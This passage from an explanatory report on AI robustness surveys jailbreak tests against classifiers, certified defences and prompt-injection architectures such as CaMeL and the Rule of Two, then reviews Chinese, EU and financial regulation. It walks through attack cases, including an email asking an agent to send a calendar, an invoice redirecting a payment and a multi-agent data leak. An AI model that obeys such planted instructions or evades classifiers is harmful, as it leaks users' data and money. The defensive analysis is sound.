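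No tester in the paid programme found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against either of the last two systems. But experts outside the programme found such jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. These are also Anthropic's own tests, and they cover only weapons, so they provide little evidence about fraud or prompt injection.

### What a robustness certificate covers

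Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee for a limited set of changes. Instead of classifying an image once, the software adds random noise to many copies, classifies each one and takes a vote. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label. An attacker who moves the original image by a distance d can reduce that share at most to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d ÷ σ). Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The winning label keeps its majority as long as d is smaller than:

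> R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Suppose σ is 0.5, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and all 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label. Then, with 99.9 per cent confidence, the true share p is at least 99.3 per cent, so R is about 1.23. The distance d is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The certificate therefore covers any change to a single brightness value, since such a change can't exceed 1. If the attacker changes all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image equally, the certificate covers changes of only about 0.003 per value, less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

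The guarantee takes 1,000 runs per decision, and 100,000 runs would raise R only to about 1.9. More noise also raises R, but it makes the picture harder to recognise. The guarantee is only that the label won't change, so it can also cover a wrong label.

A similar method for text makes many copies, hides most of the words in each at random, and takes a vote among the labels a classifier gives them. If each copy keeps 10 per cent of the words and an attacker replaces three, 0.9³ or 73 per cent of the copies contain none of the replacements. The attacker can therefore change at most 27 per cent of the votes, so a label that started with more than 77 per cent keeps its majority. With 50 replaced words, only 0.5 per cent of copies are unaffected, so the method gives no guarantee against a planted paragraph. The classifier may also be less accurate with only a tenth of the words, and voting is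 hard to apply to chatbots because two long replies rarely match closely enough to count as the same answer.

### Designs that assume the model will be fooled

Other defences restrict what can happen when a planted instruction works on the model. In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. A privileged model chooses the actions without ever reading untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

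CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns this idea into a complete system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The privileged model sees only the user's request and a description of the tools, and uses them to write a short program. The program passes untrusted material to the quarantined model and stores the results in variables whose contents the privileged model doesn't see. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value came from and checks each tool call against a security policy. A hostile document can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new action.

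CaMeL was the most effective defence overall in Ma and colleagues' test, but it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL was significantly slower than defences that only change the prompt or filter text.

Some of this loss occurs because the privileged model can't adapt its plan to a document's contents. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the quarantined model can send back only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. None of these can hold a sentence, so none can carry a written command. The design also limits the length of lists, because a long enough list of numbers could encode text.

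One of their test agents arranges meetings by email. Suppose a user wants to meet Bob, who tries to obtain the user's calendar:

1. The privileged agent reads the calendar and picks some free times. A separate email writer sends them to Bob.
2. Bob replies that Friday at 15:00 suits him, and adds an instruction to send him the whole week's calendar.
3. The quarantined agent reads the reply. It can return only times from a fixed set of one-hour slots, along with a description of the meeting that the privileged agent can't read. Even if it obeys Bob, it has no calendar to copy and no way to send an email.
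4. The privileged agent receives "Friday 15:00". It either adds the meeting to the calendar, with the description attached unread, or suggests other times.

Bob's instruction fails, but so do some legitimate requests. If he writes that he needs only 20 minutes or asks who else will attend, his message doesn't reach the privileged agent. A task counted as successful if the meeting fitted both calendars, so the results don't reflect this loss. The table shows the results for all three test agents in per cent.

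| Agent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, with defence | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8 | 22.4 | 31.7 | 0.0 |
| Scheduling | 90.0 | 91.0 | 63.0 | 0.0 |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3 | 45.0 | 98.9 | 0.0 |

The bug-fixing agent succeeded about a third less often when it received file numbers, line numbers and a bug category from a fixed list, but not the user's explanation of what had gone wrong. Designers must also choose the permitted information separately for each task, which took considerable testing in this case.

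The scheduling design seems to leave another route for an attack. Bob's description ends up in the calendar, which the privileged agent can read. If the agent reads it during a later task, it could encounter an instruction planted in the description. The experiment treated each email thread separately, so it would not have revealed this. The designers could prevent it by also treating calendar descriptions as untrusted.

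### Attacks that stay within the plan

A fixed plan limits which actions an agent takes, but an attacker may still influence their details. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the plan allows one payment and no deletions, an instruction in the invoice can't make the agent pay twice or delete the email. The plan would still let the invoice redirect the payment from Bob to someone called Mallory, because an ordinary invoice could have named Mallory as the payee. To prevent this, the operator needs a further rule, such as paying only approved suppliers.

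Guarantees for single agents can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker. The first agent retrieved the records, which contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Each agent followed its own plan correctly. The researchers had switched off CaMeL's security policies, and one against sending private data to outsiders might have stopped the email.

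On a benchmark for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent used it separately, and 0.0 per cent when the agents also passed untrusted data to each other through a separate channel. The benchmark's attacks therefore rarely exploited the weakness that remains when agents use CaMeL separately, though an attacker who knew about it could target it directly. The extra channel reduced the number of completed tasks, but the drop was modest for the strongest models.

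### The Rule of Two

Most companies won't build a system like CaMeL for every agent, so a rule that needs no new software is useful. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, within one session, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

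An agent that needs all three properties should get human approval or another reliable check. The rule extends Willison's test for data theft, because the third property also covers actions such as deleting files or paying bills.

Meta gives the example of an email assistant that could be restricted in three ways. It could read messages only from trusted senders, but would then ignore most new contacts. It could run without access to the user's real inbox, which is suitable only for testing. Or it could read everything but send new messages only to trusted people or after the user has approved them. Most users would probably choose the last option, but Meta warns that people may approve messages without looking, and that approval doesn't suit agents that work in the background.

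Before applying the rule, someone also has to check what an agent can reach, including indirectly. Cline's developers might have thought their sorting agent had no access to anything sensitive, because its link to the publishing process ran through shared storage.

### Remedies for decision bias

Limiting a model's permissions does little to stop it from favouring the first resume or marking down a text because of an earlier score. To reduce biases like these, the operator has to change what the model sees or how its answers are used to make decisions.

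Averaging a model's judgements over different orders corrects for position bias. If a model compares two candidates in both orders and prefers whichever comes first each time, the operator can treat the result as a tie. The same method works for labels and other details that have a known set of equally good alternatives. It doesn't remove a preference that stays the same in every order, such as one for longer answers.

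Removing an irrelevant field works only if nothing else reveals the same information. A resume without a name may still mention a women's football team. The operator also has to remove the name before a model summarises the resume. *Bias in the Tails* found that names affect the wording of summaries, so deleting the name afterwards would leave part of its influence in place. Auditors still need the removed information, stored separately, to check whether outcomes differ between groups.

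An explicit rule can reduce bias further, as Chun and Elkins's loan cases suggest. But the rule itself can be unfair, and the model will then apply it consistently. For example, a requirement of five years' unbroken employment could exclude parents who took time off, and a test that changes only applicants' names would not detect this.

Human review can reverse the model's mistakes, but it also adds new ones. Let e be the model's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is:

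> e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

Suppose the model is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and a reviewer corrects 60 per cent of its errors but overturns 3 per cent of its correct decisions. Review then lowers the error rate only from 5 to 4.85 per cent. If the model is wrong just 1 per cent of the time, the same reviewer raises the error rate to 3.4 per cent. As models improve, reviewers therefore need to be more selective, for example by checking only cases where the model's answer changes between runs.

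These numbers are invented, but an operator can measure the real ones by having reviewers judge cases with known answers. Some reviewers should decide before they see the model's recommendation, because people anchor on earlier judgements too. The sample should also include rejected applicants, because an employer who reviews only the shortlist will never find a good candidate the model left out.

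### Layers or limits on permissions?

Supporters of layered defences argue that no single measure has to be perfect if several together make attacks impractical. If three independent layers each stop 90 per cent of attacks, only one attack in a thousand gets through. But if attacks that pass one layer usually pass the others as well, the figure may be closer to one in ten. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, combining several detectors didn't stop the adaptive attacks. Cunningham and colleagues had more success with layers of different kinds. The errors of their probe and their separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone.

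Some evidence suggests that layered defences make attacks slower. Testers needed an average of 27 hours to find each jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against Anthropic's older classifiers. The only one they found against the whole-exchange classifier took 100 hours. Successful attacks may also produce worse answers. Two attacks that split up requests and disguised the replies lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 and 49 per cent. The extra time and lower accuracy would deter a casual attacker, but someone who can reuse a jailbreak or have a model search for one may accept them.

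Those who favour limits on permissions reply that an attack needs to succeed only once if it can empty a bank account. An agent that can't make payments avoids this risk however often attacks succeed. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid login may let an agent into a company's system without establishing what it is allowed to do there.

How much strict limits reduce an agent's usefulness depends on how much the user leaves unspecified. Ma and colleagues distinguish tasks that the user specifies fully, tasks in which the agent has to look up details such as an amount, and tasks in which a document determines the action, such as "do everything on my to-do list". With GPT-4o mini, adaptive attacks on tasks of the last type succeeded between 46 and 54 per cent of the time against three filters, since a planted command can look like another item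 on the list. Three systems that restricted the agent's actions kept the rate at or below 11 per cent for every type of task. However, two of them often did so by giving the agent only tools that read information. With only those tools, an agent can't make a payment, whether an attacker or the user requests it.

The two sides are partly concerned with different harms. If a user wants instructions for a weapon, the text itself is the harmful product, and the operator cannot block it by removing a permission, short of switching off the model. Classifiers and training are then the main options, and the resources an attack requires are a sensible measure of their value. If a stranger wants to misuse someone else's agent, the operator can often remove the dangerous permission or require approval, so it is hard to justify leaving that protection to a classifier.

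Many agents need both a limit on their actions and a filter on the text they read. Shkolnikov uses ordinary software to decide, from trusted input alone, which actions an agent may take, and a set of prompts to remove planted commands from the text the model reads. The limit on actions comes with a proof. The prompts raised the share of attacks that failed to influence the model's answers from 27 to 94 per cent, with a loss of about 4 per cent in quality. Under adaptive attacks, the share was 87 per cent. An assistant built this way wouldn't obey a command in an email to forward confidential files, but it might still give its user a misleading summary of that email.

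## What do standards and laws require?

None of the main laws and standards on AI robustness sets a maximum attack success rate or flip rate for large models. Most require developers and operators to assess the risks, take suitable measures and keep checking that these work. Some are binding law and others are advice, but regulators may use the advice to judge a company's conduct.

### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

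TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, has published three versions of this framework, one each September since 2024. In the first, TC260 lists weak robustness among the risks that come from the technology itself. It argues that deep neural networks are "normally non-linear and large in size", so changing environments or malicious interference can easily affect them, which may worsen performance and cause wrong decisions. In a separate entry on adversarial attacks, TC260 warns that carefully designed inputs can manipulate a model and cause operational failures.

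The explanation is questionable. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed too much linearity rather than too little, and Howe and colleagues found that larger models without safety training were harder to attack on some tasks but not on others. But the framework's countermeasures don't depend on the explanation. Developers should follow secure development standards from design to maintenance, remove as many security flaws and discriminatory tendencies as possible, and enhance robustness. A protection mechanism should prevent interference with the model while it runs, and systems should provide no service beyond their preset scope. An inspector could check a system's scope by comparing its functions with a list, but the framework gives no test for enhanced robustness.

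Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, introduced five levels of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on the application, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. The new version also replaced separate guidelines for developers, providers and users with guidelines for each stage of a system's life. It set up mechanisms for updating the countermeasures, according to Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025).

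TC260 warned in 2024 that security flaws in a foundation model can pass to the products that others build on it. In Version 2.0, it paid more attention to open-source models, whose defects can spread in the same way, and proposed strengthening the assessment of such flaws. Sheehan and Singer (2025) call this remedy unsatisfying in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*.

The current version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on September 14, 2026. TC260 drafted it with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, as 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports. It has an appendix on managing the risks of agents, and a column in the South Korean online newspaper OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, summarises the appendix's main rules. Each agent should have its own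 identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve high-risk operations. When an organisation retires an agent, it should revoke the agent's credentials and clear up any processes still running. The theft of Cline's publishing token shows why this cleanup matters.

### From guidance to enforceable rules in China

The framework is not binding, as Sheehan and Singer note for version 2.0 and Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television about version 3.0. But Wen added that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, according to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

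Chinese authorities also start turning such guidance into standards quickly. TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement version 1.0 about four months after its release. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks ten days after version 2.0.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a Chinese national standard, sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services. It took effect on November 1, 2025. According to a note in the English translation published by a research centre at Georgetown University, it is doubtful that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese developers compete so fiercely and replace their models so often.

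Standards can set numerical pass marks. TC260's technical document of February 2024, a forerunner of this standard, required models to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that they should not answer, and at most 5 per cent of a set that they should. A company can easily test whether its model meets these limits. But the test covers forbidden content and uses a prepared list of questions, so a model could pass and still fail against an attacker who adapts.

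Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, said that China still lacks regular professional tests for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of safety guardrails (央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)).

### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act is binding law, although companies don't have to comply with it yet. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan, as well as safety components of certain products. The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. Fines for a breach can reach €15 million or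 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

The article treats accidents and attacks separately. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether internal or in their surroundings, for example through backups. A loan-assessment system that changes its decision after a typo would raise a question under this duty. Systems must also resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data and adversarial inputs, such as a CV with a hidden instruction.

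The Act's data rules require providers to look for biases that could lead to discrimination, but they don't clearly cover every decision bias. A preference for whichever resume comes second, for example, harms no particular group, so a provider would have to treat it as a lack of accuracy or robustness.

Article 15 sets no numerical threshold, but Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for which the provider has tested the system, along with known circumstances that could affect them. If the instructions describe the test precisely enough, a customer or regulator can repeat it and compare the results.

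These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and lending. A law that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for such uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The National Law Review gives the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The European Commission proposed the postponement partly because the harmonised standards were delayed. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC write these technical standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider without such a standard to follow must justify its own choice of tests. In October 2025, the two bodies agreed on measures to speed up the work,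 aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026.

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2, 2025. For models already on the market by that date, they have until August 2027 to comply. Developers must document their models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and report serious incidents.

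The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) offers one way to show compliance. Its signatories accept that they will often have to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. They also recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work. But systemic risks are large-scale harms, such as help with building weapons, so one bank's unstable loan decisions would normally fall outside these duties.

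### Guidance on attacks and testing

NIST's taxonomy of attacks also covers defences and their limits, but it is voluntary and sets no pass mark. In January 2026, NIST asked the public for information on how to secure AI agents, and in February it announced an initiative on standards for them. Both are early steps towards guidance, and neither imposes requirements on operators yet.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations not to expect a complete fix for prompt injection. In that advice, David C argues that these attacks may never be as reliably preventable as SQL injection, so designers should limit what a manipulated model can do and watch for signs of an attack. This advice is not binding either, but an assessor can check whether a system follows much of it by inspecting the system's design, without attacking the model.

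The international standard series ISO/IEC 24029 covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which try to prove that a chosen property of a network holds for every input in a defined range. Such proofs are more practical for a small network that reads temperatures and pressures than for a language model, because nobody can list every harmless rewording of a question. The series provides methods, but users decide how much robustness is enough.

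### Rules for banks and insurers

Since May 2024, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied model risk expectations to banks that use approved internal models to calculate their capital requirements. It expects these banks to keep an inventory of all their models, including AI models, grade them by risk and have independent staff validate them. Supervisors can check whether a bank has done the validation, but the bank chooses most of the tests.

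The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has been binding on most financial firms since January 2025. It requires all but the smallest to test the IT systems behind critical or important functions at least once a year, and to consider whether they depend too heavily on one supplier. A single firm cannot see how many of its competitors depend on the same supplier, but European authorities can directly oversee suppliers that they designate as critical to the sector.

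In June 2026, China's financial regulator issued guiding opinions on the safe development and use of AI in banking and insurance, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree.

Capital rules do little to encourage robustness. Under the Basel framework, the capital a bank must hold for operational risk depends on the size of its business and, where national supervisors choose, on its past losses. Giving an agent access to its payment system therefore doesn't raise a bank's capital requirement unless the agent causes losses, and in some countries even those losses don't affect the requirement.

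### Can a company meet a duty to be robust?

To be useful, a numerical limit on failures would have to specify the type of attacker, the number of attempts and the harm that counts as a failure. Under a limit of 1 per cent alone, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would have passed Reflection's static test for prompt injection but failed Google DeepMind's adaptive one.

Limits on failure rates work better for natural perturbations, because a tester can sample them at random. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, the tester needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. The result holds only for the version tested and for similar cases. A provider that updates its model every month would have to repeat the test each time and know the right answer in all 30,000 cases.

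Regulators respond that the duty is proportionate and ongoing. The EU requires robustness to be "appropriate", not perfect. In China, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told 央广网 that testers adjust the content, scope and scenarios of their tests as the technology changes. Companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks.

The Chinese law firm Han Kun takes a similar view of legal liability in *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（四）*, an article about AI in robots and other machines. The firm argues that the law does not usually require a model to be free of mistakes. Whether a company has taken reasonable care depends on the product's purpose, how foreseeable the error was, the possible harm and what was technically feasible. For example, a company may test a warehouse robot among tidy shelves in good light, then sell it for a warehouse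 where people constantly cross its path and the light varies. The test results would not support the company's promises about how the robot performs there, even if its average accuracy in the tests was high.

Han Kun recommends turning such promises into conditions a company can test, including the lighting, noise and network quality in which the product has to work. The tests should cover the whole sequence from the model's judgement to the machine's movement. Following a standard for training data does not prove that a product suits a particular use. A test report may not apply to the product on sale, since changing the prompt, the plug-ins or the documents the model searches can alter how the product behaves.

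Companies may be unable to judge what is proportionate, which is the strongest reason to doubt the regulators' answer. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, calls risk assessments for AI "significantly limited", because nobody fully understands how advanced models can fail and nobody can examine every use of a general-purpose model. A continuous duty can also become mere paperwork if a company keeps repeating weak tests.

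A company can therefore meet a duty to take care, but it can't show that its model will withstand every attack. The duty has force only if test results can change what the company does. Han Kun suggests that a company that finds serious errors in a particular setting should improve the model, restrict its use, add human review or delay the feature. If it accepts the remaining risk instead, it should record its reasons, who approved the decision and how it will monitor the system.

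Rules about permissions are easier to enforce than rules about the model's behaviour. An inspector can check whether ordinary software stops an agent from paying an unapproved supplier, or keeps a robot below a certain speed, and a new version of the model doesn't invalidate the result. When a model ranks job applicants, the harm comes from the rankings themselves, so a regulator still has to test those rankings, and repeat the tests after every update.
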